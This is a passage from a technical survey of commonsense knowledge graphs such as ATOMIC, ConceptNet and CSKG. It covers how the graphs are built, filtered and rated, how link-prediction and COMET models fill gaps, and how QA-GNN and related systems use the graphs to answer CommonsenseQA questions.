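| ATOMIC 2020, same seven relations | 0.6 million | 86.8% | 0.5 million |
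| ATOMIC-10X, no critic | 6.5 million | 78.5% | 5.1 million |
| Mildest cutoff | 5.1 million | 88.4% | 4.5 million |
| Second cutoff | 4.4 million | 91.5% | 4.0 million |
| Third cutoff | 3.0 million | 95.3% | 2.9 million |
| Strictest cutoff | 2.5 million | 96.4% | 2.4 million |

The mildest cutoff removes many errors while losing relatively few acceptable triples. The strictest removes about 4 million triples, roughly two-thirds of which raters would have accepted. A mild cutoff therefore suits builders who need coverage, while the strictest may suit those whose programs can't tolerate errors. The critic learned from the same kind of judgement that West and colleagues later used to measure accuracy, so the 96.4% figure partly reflects how well the critic predicts what raters will accept.

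West and colleagues estimate that ATOMIC-10X cost about $6,000, or a tenth of a cent per triple, compared with $40,000, or six cents per triple, for the equivalent part of ATOMIC 2020. They also report that ATOMIC-10X has more distinct words and tails overall, but it isn't more varied for every relation. GPT-3 produced over a million triples for xReact, the relation that describes feelings, with only about 2,000 different tails. The 62,000 xReact triples that people wrote for ATOMIC 2020 have about 12,000.

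GPT-3 learned from text, so it could pass reporting bias on to the graph. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, tested for this bias by querying GPT-3 and Google's PaLM about the typical colours of objects. Smaller models had amplified the bias, but very large ones overcame some of it. Colour may be an easy case, though. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026), which studies models trained on images and captions, points out that black looks much the same on a shoe and on a horse, so a model can apply what it learns about one to the other. "Before a game" and "before an exam" look quite different, and the paper puts the share of training data useful for learning such temporal reasoning at only 0.2%. This evidence concerns captions, but text could have similar gaps, which would matter for ATOMIC because its relations also cover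 what comes before and after events.

The 78.5% figure applies to one early model. Two smaller models that West and colleagues tried reached about 72%. Current models are far more capable than GPT-3 and would probably need less filtering.

### Merging existing graphs

Merging existing sources may increase coverage without collecting new facts. *CSKG* (Ilievski, Szekely and Zhang, 2020) combines seven sources: ConceptNet, ATOMIC, the commonsense part of Wikidata, the dictionary database WordNet, Roget's thesaurus, FrameNet and Visual Genome. FrameNet describes types of situation and the roles people and things play in them. Visual Genome contains images in which people have labelled objects, their attributes and their relationships.

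Ilievski and colleagues first gave the relations common names, reusing ConceptNet's wherever they could. FrameNet's "is causative of", for instance, became Causes. This sometimes discards detail. CSKG reduces Visual Genome's relation labels from about 42,000 different ones to three. Every relationship between two objects becomes LocatedNear, so a picture of a man riding a horse contributes only the fact that men are found near horses.

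Matching nodes was harder. To connect WordNet with Wikidata, a program retrieved 50 candidate Wikidata items for each WordNet sense, used a language model to compare the descriptions, and proposed the closest match. Seventeen students then checked the proposals, one student per link, and rejected nearly half, accepting 57,145 of about 112,000. For ATOMIC, ConceptNet and Roget, the program linked nodes only if their labels matched exactly. Ilievski and colleagues gave ATOMIC's nodes simplified second labels, such as "accepts invitation" for "PersonX accepts PersonY's invitation", to help them match.

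Merging the matched nodes left CSKG with 2.16 million nodes and 6 million edges. It raised the average number of edges per node only from 5.26 to 5.55, so the sources remain mostly separate. Over half of the edges are the vague or lexical links RelatedTo, Synonym and Antonym. Duplicates also remain. "Caffeine", the misspelling "caffine" and "the active ingredient caffeine" are three separate nodes, and 18 nodes are labeled "scene".

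Adding edges to a knowledge graph doesn't necessarily make it more helpful. Ilievski and colleagues discuss a question about where a lizard lives. The answer is a tropical rainforest, and ConceptNet already had the triple (lizard, AtLocation, tropical rainforest). CSKG added that "tropical" is an instance of "place" and that water may be tropical, but it still lacked the useful fact that rainforests are warm.

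Wikidata contributes mainly categories. Ilievski and colleagues translated the Wikidata links that survived their filters into 15 ConceptNet relations and removed duplicates. This left 101,771 links, less than 0.01% of Wikidata, and 71% of them were IsA links. Only 2,386 also appeared in ConceptNet. That count required identical labels, so it misses facts that the two graphs word differently, but even with a generous allowance for those, most of the Wikidata facts would be new to ConceptNet. The study didn't measure how many of these Wikidata facts people would judge true.

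### The ATOMIC 2020 accuracy study

Projects that rate their own graphs use different questions and different standards, which makes their figures hard to compare. Hwang and colleagues put four graphs through one procedure. They drew 3,000 triples from each and recruited 173 Mechanical Turk workers who had passed a test on six sample triples. The workers read each triple in plain English, with xWant, for example, as "as a result, PersonX wants". They rated it on a four-point scale:

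- always or often true
- sometimes true or likely
- far-fetched or never true
- invalid, meaning that it makes no sense

The first two ratings counted as acceptance and the last two as rejection. Workers could also decline to judge a triple about something unfamiliar, such as whether klebsiella is part of bacteria. Three workers rated each triple, and the majority decided whether it was accepted.

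| Graph | Accepted | Rejected | No judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATOMIC 2020 | 91.3% | 6.5% | 2.2% |
| ATOMIC | 88.5% | 10.0% | 1.5% |
| ConceptNet, commonsense subset | 88.6% | 7.5% | 3.9% |
| TransOMCS | 41.7% | 53.4% | 4.9% |

The three graphs that people wrote have similar scores, and Hwang and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between ATOMIC 2020 and ATOMIC. ATOMIC 2020's small lead also depends on how the scores are averaged. Its 91.3% equals the plain average of the scores for its 23 relations, so xReason counts as much as ObjectUse, which has about 500 times as many triples. Several of the largest relations scored below average, including ObjectUse (82.3%) and xEffect (80.8%). Weighting each relation's score by its number of triples gives about 88%, which is almost the same as ATOMIC's score and is the figure to expect for a triple picked at random from the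 whole graph.

TransOMCS is clearly worse, and it did worse in Hwang and colleagues' test than in Zhang and colleagues' own. The share of triples accepted fell from 56% to 41.7% for the whole graph, and from 87% to 65.3% for what each study called the top 1%. It fell even though Hwang and colleagues required only two out of three workers to agree, while Zhang and colleagues required four out of five. Sampling error may explain part of the drop, since Zhang and colleagues rated only 100 triples per set, which gives the 56% a margin of about ten percentage points either way. Averaging by relation may explain some of the rest.

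### What "true or likely" establishes

A triple passes if most raters think it holds at least sometimes, so the 91.3% is the share of triples that are reasonable guesses and doesn't measure how often each guess is right. In both versions of ATOMIC, raters marked most of the accepted triples about social life "sometimes or likely" rather than "always or often". For example, ATOMIC 2020 records that someone who runs out of steam drinks some water. If a chain has three such links and each holds independently half the time, the whole chain holds one time in eight.

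Raters can also reject useful triples. ObjectUse scored well below ConceptNet's UsedFor, which reached 96.3%, and Hwang and colleagues attribute this to the improvised uses they had deliberately collected. Workers had to judge whether a statement was true or likely, and wearing a popcorn bucket as a hat is neither, although it is possible. Facts about improvised uses might still help a robot that needs a container and doesn't have one.

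The ratings reflect what one group of people believes, and the raters often disagreed. Their agreement was 0.46 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, which counts as moderate. A misconception that most raters share would pass the check. Raters also see only triples that are in the graph, so a graph can score high and still have large gaps in coverage.

Facts that the critic accepts still may not be useful. *CAR* (2023) trained question-answering models on ATOMIC-10X, filtered at several critic-score cutoffs. Even with a strict cutoff, none did better than models trained on the much smaller ATOMIC.

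## How models predict facts missing from the graph

A commonsense knowledge graph will be missing many facts however it is built, but a model can try to predict some of them. In link prediction, the model estimates whether a given relation holds between two phrases that are already nodes in the graph. A knowledge model, which is a language model trained on the graph's triples, writes the tail of a triple as new text, so it can also handle events that aren't in the graph.

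### Scoring a candidate triple

A link-prediction model represents each node and each relation as a vector, or list of numbers. DistMult, one of the simplest such models, multiplies the vectors of the head, relation and tail position by position and adds up the results:

s(h, r, t) = h₁r₁t₁ + h₂r₂t₂ + … + hₙrₙtₙ

Suppose a graph doesn't record where bread is found, and that training on its other triples has produced these vectors, invented for this example:

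- bread = (2, 1, 1)
- AtLocation = (1, 2, −1)
- basket = (1, 2, 1)
- garage = (1, 0, 3)

The score for (bread, AtLocation, basket) is 2 + 4 − 1 = 5, and the score for (bread, AtLocation, garage) is 2 + 0 − 3 = −1, so the model ranks the basket above the garage. Vectors in real models often have hundreds of positions, and a single position seldom has a meaning a person could name. Training starts from arbitrary numbers and adjusts them until the stored triples score higher than other triples.

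Multiplication gives the same result in any order, so DistMult also gives (basket, AtLocation, bread) a score of 5, although baskets aren't found inside bread. ComplEx, a related model, uses complex numbers, so it can score the two directions differently.

Training also requires false triples for contrast, and commonsense graphs store few of them. Malaviya, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2020), in *Commonsense Knowledge Base Completion with Structural and Semantic Context*, counted every tail as false if the training data didn't list it for that head and relation. This closed-world assumption penalises the model for giving a high score to a true fact that nobody entered, even though the model is supposed to find such facts. The method still works to some extent because nearly all of the tens of thousands of possible tails for a given head are wrong.

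### Why sparse graphs are hard to complete

The density of a graph is the share of possible links that it contains. With N nodes there are N(N − 1) ordered pairs, so

D = edges / (N(N − 1))

Malaviya and colleagues used a part of ConceptNet with 100,000 edges and 78,088 nodes. Its density is about 1.6 × 10⁻⁵, so roughly one ordered pair of nodes in 61,000 has a link. They compared it with ATOMIC and FB15K-237, a standard test set of encyclopaedic facts from Freebase.

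| Training graph | Nodes | Edges | Density | Average incoming links per node |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConceptNet, 100,000 edges | 78,088 | 100,000 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.25 |
| ATOMIC | 256,570 | 610,536 | 9.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.25 |
| FB15K-237 | 14,505 | 272,115 | 1.2 × 10⁻³ | 16.98 |

FB15K-237 is about 80 times as dense as the ConceptNet set, partly because it has fewer nodes, and the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of nodes. The last column better indicates how much a model has to learn from. A typical Freebase node has 17 incoming links to help determine its vector, while a ConceptNet node typically has one.

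Commonsense graphs are sparse mainly because their nodes are free text. "Prevent tooth decay" and "tooth decay" are separate nodes in ConceptNet, so what a model learns about one doesn't carry over to the other unless a link joins them. To test whether sparsity itself hurts prediction, Malaviya and colleagues removed links from FB15K-237 and retrained ConvTransE, a strong link-prediction model that uses a small neural network in place of DistMult's multiplication. Its scores fell quickly as they removed more links.

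### Adding similarity between phrases

A language model can detect that two differently worded phrases are related. Malaviya and colleagues trained BERT, an early language model, on the graph's phrases and used it to turn each phrase into a vector. They fed these vectors to ConvTransE and also used them to add artificial links between nodes whose vectors pointed in nearly the same direction (a cosine similarity of at least 0.95, where 1 means the same direction). This added 122,618 links to the ConceptNet set, more than doubling its size. The new links serve only as extra routes for a graph neural network to pass information between nodes, and don't count as facts.

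Early in training, the graph vectors contained nothing useful, so the combined model relied almost entirely on the BERT vectors. Malaviya and colleagues therefore blanked out the BERT vectors at the start and restored them gradually over the first 100 passes through the data.

To test a model, researchers hid one end of a known triple and had the model rank all the nodes as candidates to fill it. A correct answer scores 1 if ranked first, 1/2 if ranked second, 1/3 if ranked third, and so on. The average of these scores is the mean reciprocal rank, multiplied here by 100.

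| Model | ConceptNet set | ATOMIC |
|---|---|---|
| DistMult | 9.0 | 12.4 |
| ComplEx | 11.4 | 14.2 |
| ConvTransE | 18.7 | 12.9 |
| ConvTransE with graph network and similarity links | 30.0 | 13.9 |
| ConvTransE with BERT | 49.6 | 12.3 |
| ConvTransE with all of these | 51.1 | 10.3 |

On ConceptNet, most of the gain came from BERT. The similarity links added less than a point. The graph network also added little on top of BERT, and that gain depended on training with samples of the graph to save memory. With the whole graph in memory, BERT alone scored 52.3, and adding the graph network and similarity links lowered the score to 50.2.

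None of this helped much on ATOMIC, where plain ComplEx scored highest. Malaviya and colleagues suggest that the ordinary text used to train BERT already contained facts like ConceptNet's. A sentence such as "John bought plastic cups for the party" helps a model predict (cups, MadeOf, plastic), but few sentences state what a person needs to do before an event.

The scores also understate how many predictions are reasonable. For "PersonX wins two tickets", the stored effect was "elated and excited". The model predicted "elated" and "excited" as two separate tails, and the test counted both as wrong. Malaviya and colleagues therefore also asked crowd workers to judge samples. The workers accepted that a painter can paint on canvas but rejected (wallet, MadeOf, money). They also rejected the prediction that someone who calls a taxi first needs to get in the car, because the two events are related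 but happen in the opposite order.

### Linking ATOMIC's events to one another

ATOMIC also has a structural gap. Workers wrote tails for the starting events but not for the tails themselves. When X asks Y to marry, one stored effect is that Y says yes, but that effect has no tails of its own. Shen, Wu and Xia (2022) set out to add the missing links in *Dense-ATOMIC*.

They first rewrote the tails to look like the starting events, so that "smiles" became "X smiles" or "Y smiles". This removed the word "to", which had distinguished what people want from what happens to them, so they merged xWant and xEffect into a single relation, xAfter. Next they trained RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, to read two events and predict the relation between them, or that there is none. This method ignores the graph's structure, so sparsity doesn't hinder it in the same way, but it needs many unrelated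 pairs to learn from. When the training data left out randomly mismatched events, the share of predicted links that matched a hand-labelled test set fell from 68% to 36%.

Checking every pair among some 280,000 events would have taken too much computation, so Shen and colleagues checked only pairs within each starting event's group of tails and pairs across a sample of the groups.

| | ATOMIC | Dense-ATOMIC |
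|---|---|---|
| Single links | 696,321 | 1,967,373 |
| Paths of two links | 19,231 | 10,658,242 |
| Paths of three links | 509 | 67,888,373 |

The number of links almost tripled, well short of the tenfold increase mentioned in the paper's introduction, but the number of longer paths grew enormously. One new path runs from X going back home, to X becoming sleepy, to X going to bed.

Human judges accepted 80% of the predicted links on the test set. They accepted 91% of links within a group but only 62% of links between groups, which connect previously separate parts of the graph. Errors also build up along a path. Judges found 69% of randomly chosen two-link paths reasonable, and 50% of four-link paths. Even when every link is true, a path can drift off the subject. Shen and colleagues give the example of Beethoven, who owned a piano, which is black, although Beethoven has nothing to do with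 the colour. They found that keeping only paths whose first and last events were also directly linked raised the four-link figure to 74%. However, this rule discards paths between events with no direct link, where a long path may be most useful.

### COMET: writing the tail

*COMET* (Bosselut, Rashkin and colleagues, 2019) starts with GPT, a language model already trained on a large amount of text, and trains it further on triples from ATOMIC or ConceptNet. The resulting model reads a head and a relation and writes the tail one word at a time. For example, given "take a nap" and Causes, it should write "have energy".

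Training minimises the loss

L = −Σ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where the sum covers only the words of the tail and each word's probability depends on everything before it, including the head and the relation. Suppose the model gives "have" a probability of 0.2 after "take a nap" and Causes, and then gives "energy" a probability of 0.5. The loss is −ln 0.2 − ln 0.5, or about 2.3. If training raises the two probabilities to 0.4 and 0.8, the loss falls to about 1.1.

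Much of what COMET generates comes from GPT's earlier training on text. The only fact about mangoes in the ConceptNet training data was that they are used for salsa, yet COMET generated (mango, IsA, fruit). An identical network without the earlier training generated (mango, IsA, spice), a fair guess from the salsa fact alone. Putting the relations into English also helped. COMET generated "purity" as what a dove symbolizes when Bosselut and colleagues wrote SymbolOf as ordinary words, but "submarine" when they used an arbitrary code for the relation.

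For ConceptNet, human judges accepted 91.7% of COMET's tails. About 59% of the triples were not in the training data, though some of these were only trimmed versions of stored ones. Fewer than 4% had a tail phrase that was new to the graph. For ATOMIC, judges accepted 77.5% of COMET's tails when it gave only its most likely answer, compared with 86.2% of human-written tails. When it gave ten answers, the average fell to about 56%. Some of that drop is an artefact of requiring ten answers, because when the right answer is "none", the other nine must be wrong. But a program that needs many possible consequences of an event will still have to accept more bad ones.

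### The 2020 comparison with GPT-3

By 2020 GPT-3 could complete such triples from a few examples in its prompt, without further training. Hwang and colleagues compared it with COMET on 5,000 heads and relations from ATOMIC 2020, using the same rating scale as in their accuracy study. None of the heads had appeared in COMET's training data.

| Model | Trained on ATOMIC 2020 | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
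| GPT2-XL | no | 36.6% |
| GPT-3 | no, examples in the prompt | 73.0% |
| COMET, built on GPT2-XL | yes | 72.5% |
| COMET, built on BART | yes | 84.5% |

BART is a language model with about 400 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), and GPT-3 has 175 billion. BART's lead of nearly 12 points was Hwang and colleagues' main evidence that a carefully built graph was still valuable. But the lead depended on the choice of model, since GPT2-XL trained on the same graph only matched GPT-3. The comparison also favored COMET, which had learned from a large set of triples what kind of answer the raters would see as normal, while GPT-3 had only the examples in its prompt.

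The experiment leaves open what COMET gets from the graph. The test heads were new to it, so its information about them must have come mostly from ordinary text. Hwang and colleagues suggest that the triples may do more to train COMET to express knowledge than to supply it. The results for hindrances, or things that might prevent an event, fit this reading. GPT2-XL gave plausible answers 1.3% of the time, compared with 85% for COMET built on BART. GPT2-XL's training text probably contained plenty about obstacles, so its low score more likely came from misinterpreting the prompt.

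The quality of the training examples also matters. Hwang and colleagues trained BART on TransOMCS, the large graph extracted from parsed text, and raters accepted only 23.8% of the resulting tails. GPT2-XL did slightly better on the same test without any training on the graph.

### Tests of newer models

Models from 2025 and 2026 follow written instructions far better than GPT-3 did, so a plain description of a relation may now achieve much of what once required training on a million triples. No one seems to have published a repeat of the 2020 ratings, which would show how far COMET's lead has shrunk or reversed. The available tests use related tasks instead.

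*PCoKG* (Li, Wang and Zhou, 2026) reports the nearest test. Large language models wrote ATOMIC-style tails for people of different personality types, and models' new answers were then scored by how many words they shared with those tails. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini, given one example each, scored 13.4 and 14.3 on a measure of the longest matching sequence of words. A model with only half a billion parameters scored 31.4 after training on PCoKG. This is weak evidence that the small model has better common sense, because it had learned from more than 460,000 tails in the same style as the reference tails, and a large model that gave an equally sensible answer in different words would score poorly. Three psychology students rated 1,440 of the stored tails for coherence and gave them an average of 1.78 out of 2. Large models wrote those tails, and other models debated and screened the drafts,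 so large models can evidently write good tails with some checking.

Gawin, Sun and Kejriwal (2025), in *Navigating Semantic Relations*, asked gpt-4o-mini, a small, cheap model, to identify the ConceptNet relation between two nodes. They gave it examples of each relation but not the relations' names. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, it scored 0.385 when choosing among five relations and 0.094 when choosing among all of them, often defaulting to IsA. Only the label stored in ConceptNet counted as correct, but two concepts can reasonably have several relations, so some of the "errors" may be good answers. Estecha-Garitagoitia, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Commonsense Generation and Evaluation for Dialogue Systems using Large Language Models*, found a similar problem with ATOMIC. GPT-4 wrote lines of dialogue to express each of 12 relations, but when it later had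 to identify the relation from the line, its first choice was right only 24% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing. The researchers suspect that the relations' definitions overlap.

Even stronger models have difficulty judging borderline cases. In *STRIVE*, Baghel, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2026) asked models to write sets of four sentences that differ only in who performs an action. In one set, the person catching a football with their hands on the pitch is a goalkeeper, a referee, an ice hockey player or a ballerina, in order of falling plausibility. A set failed if even one person was misplaced or if the four would not look different in a picture. GPT-5.1 produced an acceptable set 28% of the time in a single attempt and 75% of the time when it could revise after feedback. The hardest cases were the somewhat implausible ones, like the hockey player, which the best model judged correctly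 only 57% of the time. People also disagreed most about these cases, so part of the difficulty is that the cases are ambiguous.

Models also struggle with longer chains of consequences. Xiong, Ding and colleagues (2025) report in *Com²* that large models do about as well as people on simple commonsense questions but have trouble with matters such as the long-term effects of an event, although more time to reason helps.

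COMET is still in use. For example, *Dynamic Commonsense Coordination for Empathetic Response Generation* (2026) describes a dialogue system that uses the BART version to infer a speaker's feelings and state of mind from what they write.

### From one event to a class of events

People seldom need a separate fact for each new event, because they can recognise it as a case of something familiar. Conceptualization gives a program a version of this ability by replacing a specific thing or event with a broader concept, so that a fact about one case can apply to others. In *On the Role of Entity and Event Level Conceptualization in Generalizable Reasoning*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2024) review over 150 papers and describe how this works for both things and events.

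A program might group apples, pears and grapes under "fruit" and turn "apples are delicious" into "fruit is delicious". It might also group events, such as Sam playing with his dog, Alex dancing in a club and Bob doing yoga, under "relaxing events". If the graph records that Bob feels relaxed after yoga, the program can form a general triple by replacing the head with "a relaxing event" and keeping the tail. Given a new event, Charlie painting the sunset, the program classes it as relaxing and infers that Charlie feels relaxed, although the graph contains nothing about painting.

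AbstractATOMIC applies this to ATOMIC's heads. Its builders parsed each event to find the parts they could generalise, then looked up candidate concepts in WordNet and in Probase, a large collection of categories drawn from web pages. A trained model and human annotators checked the results. According to Wang and colleagues' survey, AbstractATOMIC contains 503,588 concepts for 21,493 events, and CANDLE, a later collection produced with large language models, has about 6.2 million. The survey also reports that COMET improves consistently when its training data includes general triples, and improves further when a program turns those triples into new specific ones.

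The concept may not suit the event, as when the dancer in the club is working a shift, or it may be right but too broad for the tail. Suppose PersonX drinks coffee and then stays awake. Coffee is a kind of drink, but someone who has a drink won't necessarily stay awake. Checking only that coffee is a drink would miss this error, so builders have to test the general triple as well as the category.

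### How generated facts go wrong

Knowledge models tend to generate tails that are true of almost anything. Bosselut and colleagues published a random sample of COMET's new triples, and "happy" was the answer in three of the six that concerned feelings. It described X after moving house, Y when X gives birth, and others when X goes out with friends. The training objective encourages this, because a word that fits thousands of events keeps the loss low across all of them, while a more informative word risks a high loss wherever it doesn't fit. Asking for more answers may only produce rewordings. Given that X needs a good grade, COMET's ten suggestions for what X wants included "to study hard", "study hard", "to study more" and "to study". When Shen and colleagues retrained it with links from Dense-ATOMIC, the suggestions became somewhat more varied.

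A second weakness is that COMET's only input is the head and the relation. In the same sample, it infers that X gives Y some pills "to help". That is the best guess from the sentence alone, but a program using COMET to read a murder mystery would get the same answer even if the previous page had described the poison. Users can put more of the story into the head, though COMET learned from short events and may not handle long ones well. The 2026 dialogue system runs COMET separately on the conversation and on a description of the speaker's situation, and then must reconcile the two sets of inferences. Li and colleagues added personality to each triple as a fourth element, so that someone who makes money may plan to share it with family or to study the theory behind it, depending on their personality type. Personality is only one aspect of context, and psychologists have criticized the Myers-Briggs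 types they used.

A generated tail also has no record of its source. In ConceptNet, a user can look up where an edge came from and delete it if it is wrong. COMET also generated the claim that dust is found in the fridge, but this error can't be traced to a stored sentence or contributor, and there is no single entry to delete. COMET's probabilities are a poor substitute for a source. When Malaviya and colleagues ranked ConceptNet tails by these probabilities, the mean reciprocal rank was about 6, compared with 51 for their best link-prediction model. A phrase's probability depends on its length and how common its words are, as well as on whether the fact is true. Judging how far to trust a generated fact therefore requires something else, such as a separately trained critic or a person.

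## How a graph is used to answer questions about text

Researchers have mostly tested commonsense graphs on text by using them to answer multiple-choice questions. The usual test is CommonsenseQA, a set of five-choice questions that crowd workers wrote from ConceptNet links. One question is, "Where can I stand on a river to see water falling without getting wet?" The options are a waterfall, a bridge, a valley, a stream and the bottom, and the right answer is a bridge.

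### Writing questions from ConceptNet

For *CommonsenseQA*, Talmor, Herzig and colleagues (2018) wanted questions that people find easy but a program can't answer by word association alone. They kept 22 of ConceptNet's relations, leaving out vague ones such as RelatedTo, and discarded triples with long phrases or with a head and tail that looked nearly the same. They grouped the remaining triples into sets of three with the same head and relation. One set linked "river" by AtLocation to "waterfall", "bridge" and "valley".

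A worker saw the head and the three tails, but not the relation, and wrote three questions, each with a different tail as its only right answer. Workers had to avoid giveaway words, such as "open" when the answer was "door". They then added two more wrong answers to each question, one from ConceptNet with the same relation to the head and one of their own. Talmor and colleagues kept a question if at least one of two other workers answered it correctly. This produced 12,247 questions, at a cost of 33 cents each. Later studies use a version with 12,102.

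Because of this design, the triple behind a question isn't enough to answer it. ConceptNet links "river" by AtLocation to four of the five options in the example, so a program that only looks up that link must guess among them. Most of the difficulty comes from the wrong answers. On the real set, people scored 89% and BERT-large, trained on the questions, scored 56%. BERT-large's score rose to 92% when random ConceptNet phrases replaced the wrong answers.

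The recipe also favours systems that use ConceptNet, since nearly every option is a node close to the question's main concept. Questions from other sources would be harder to match to the graph. The set is also narrow, since the AtLocation relation supplied 47% of the questions. Ten workers wrote more than 85% of the set, so a model trained on it may learn their habits. *mCSQA* (2024) extends the recipe to several languages. Language models write its questions, and both models and people check them.

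### From words to a subgraph

*KagNet* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2019) is an early version of the full pipeline, and later systems kept its outline. The program handles each answer option separately, so the river question becomes five question-answer pairs, each with its own subgraph.

The method starts with entity linking, which compares the words and short phrases in each pair with ConceptNet's node names. It first reduces words to their dictionary forms and drops very common ones. For the pair with "bridge", it would probably match "stand", "river", "see", "water", "fall", "wet" and "bridge". Lin and colleagues found at least two matching nodes for over 98% of pairs.

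The next step is to find paths between these nodes. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Multi-Hop Relational Reasoning for Knowledge-Aware Question Answering*, collect every node that lies on a path of two links between any two matched nodes, and then add all the edges among the nodes collected. They also store a reversed copy of each edge, so a path can run against the original direction. Suppose the graph contains these triples, of which only the first is known to come from ConceptNet:

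- (river, AtLocation, bridge)
- (see, RelatedTo, view)
- (view, AtLocation, bridge)
- (stand, RelatedTo, card game)
- (bridge, IsA, card game)

The program would add "view", which lies between "see" and "bridge" and could help. It would also add "card game", because blackjack players can "stand" and bridge is a game as well as a structure.

Feng and colleagues merge similar relations before retrieval to make the graph denser. For example, they combine HasPrerequisite and HasSubevent into a single relation, so the graph no longer distinguishes what has to happen before an event from what happens during it.

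*QA-GNN* (Yasunaga, Ren and colleagues, 2021) uses a language model to deal with irrelevant nodes. It appends each node's name to the text of the question and answer, and uses the probability that the model assigns to the name as the node's relevance score. "View" should score higher than "card game" after a sentence about standing on a river. *QA-GNN* keeps the 200 highest-scoring nodes. Many subgraphs have fewer nodes than that, so "card game" may well be kept, but its low score is passed to the next stage, where the network can learn to give it less weight. *VisKG-LM* (Peng, Jin and colleagues, 2026), for instance, still uses this retrieval procedure.

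### How QA-GNN scores an answer

QA-GNN adds the question itself to the subgraph as a new node, called the context node. RoBERTa encodes the question and one answer option as a single text, and the resulting vector becomes the node's starting value. The program links the context node to every node it matched in the text, using one type of link for words from the question and another for words from the answer. The other nodes get their starting vectors from a language model that was given ConceptNet's triples as sentences.

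A graph neural network then updates all the nodes in five rounds. In each round, every node t receives messages from its neighbours and from itself:

hₜ(new) = hₜ + f(Σ αₛₜ mₛₜ)

Here hₜ is the node's current vector, mₛₜ is the message from node s, and αₛₜ is the weight of that message. The sum runs over all senders, and f is a small neural network. The message depends on the sender's vector, the relation between the two nodes, and whether each node came from the question, the answer or neither.

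The weights come from a score γₛₜ for each pair of linked nodes, which depends on the same information and on the relevance scores:

αₛₜ = exp(γₛₜ) / Σᵤ exp(γₛᵤ)

The sum in the denominator covers every node u that s can send to, including s itself, so the weights on the messages s sends add up to one. Suppose "river" has a score of 2 for "bridge", 1 for "water" and 0 for itself. The exponentials are about 7.4, 2.7 and 1, which gives weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. "River" therefore sends its strongest message to "bridge".

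Five rounds let information travel from the context node into the graph, across a few links and back. QA-GNN then computes the probability of answer a to question q:

P(a | q) ∝ exp(MLP(z_LM, z_GNN, g))

The MLP is another small neural network that turns its three inputs into a single score. z_LM is RoBERTa's original encoding of the text, z_GNN is the context node's vector after the five rounds, and g is a summary of the other nodes. Suppose the waterfall scores 1, the bridge 2, the valley and the stream 0, and the bottom −1. Exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials gives the bridge a probability of 59% and the waterfall 22%.

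Training adjusts RoBERTa and the graph network together to raise the probability of the right answer. Nobody marks which triples are relevant, so the network can learn to use the graph in any way that improves accuracy, including ways that have little to do with the facts in the graph.

Yasunaga and colleagues removed parts of the system in turn and measured its accuracy on the 1,221 development questions, which researchers use to compare versions of a model before the final test.

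| Version of QA-GNN | Development accuracy |
|---|---|
| Complete | 76.5% |
| No links between the context node and the graph | 74.8% |
| Context node linked to every node | 76.4% |
| No relevance scores | 75.6% |
| No information on where nodes came from | 75.4% |
| No relation labels | 75.6% |

Removing the connection between the question and the graph lowers the score most, but by less than two points, or about 21 questions. Removing the relation labels lowers it by only about one point, although the network then has no direct information about whether an edge means UsedFor or Antonym. The node vectors may still contain some of that information, because the language model that produced them had processed the triples with their relations.

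### What KagNet, MHGRN and GreaseLM do differently

KagNet lists each path of up to three links between a question node and an answer node. It discards about a third of these paths because they contain implausible triples, then uses an LSTM, a type of neural network, to process each remaining path link by link. KagNet also learns how much weight to give each path and each pair of nodes. These weights are easy to inspect, but the number of paths grows exponentially with their length.

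MHGRN, Feng and colleagues' system, also works with whole paths but doesn't list them. Counting reversed relations, 34 relation types allow 39,304 sequences of three. MHGRN scores only the 34 single relations and the 1,156 adjacent pairs, then combines these scores to weight any sequence. Scoring pairs helps it avoid chains that make little sense, such as AtLocation followed by CapableOf. It can still report the path with the highest weight. Feng and colleagues illustrate how a path can support an answer with a question about a child sitting at a desk. ConceptNet links "child" by AtLocation to "classroom", and "classroom" by Synonym to the right answer, "schoolroom".

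QA-GNN compresses RoBERTa's representation of the text into one vector before the graph network starts, so the graph cannot change how RoBERTa processes the question. *GreaseLM* (Zhang, Bosselut and colleagues, 2022) lets information flow both ways. The first 19 of RoBERTa's 24 layers process only the text. In each of the last five, a special token in the text and a special node in the graph exchange information, which then spreads to the other words and nodes in the next layer. Removing this exchange lowered accuracy on the development set from 78.5% to 76.5%, about the same as QA-GNN's.

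GreaseLM also depends heavily on the nodes' starting vectors. With random vectors, its development accuracy was 60.8%, lower than the 73.1% that RoBERTa reached without a graph. Vectors learned from the graph's own links raised it to 77.7%, so the vectors don't have to come from a language model.

### Accuracy on CommonsenseQA

The official test answers are secret, so Lin and colleagues set aside 1,241 of the training questions as an "in-house" test. The table shows results from 2020 to 2022, all with RoBERTa-large, a model with about 355 million parameters, tiny by present standards. RGCN is an older graph network that uses relation labels but doesn't weight individual neighbours. DRGN, from *Dynamic Relevance Graph Network for Knowledge-Aware Question Answering* (Zheng and Kordjamshidi, 2022), adds links between nodes with similar vectors.

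| Added to RoBERTa-large | Development | In-house test |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.1% | 68.7% |
| RGCN | 72.7% | 68.4% |
| KagNet | 73.5% | 69.0% |
| MHGRN | 74.5% | 71.1% |
| QA-GNN | 76.5% | 73.4% |
| DRGN | 78.2% | 74.0% |
| GreaseLM | 78.5% | 74.2% |

RGCN and KagNet barely changed the result, so access to ConceptNet alone isn't enough to improve accuracy much. QA-GNN's gain of 4.7 points means 58 more right answers. Its lead over MHGRN is large enough to take seriously, but GreaseLM answers only about ten more questions correctly than QA-GNN, whose own score varies by about that much between training runs.

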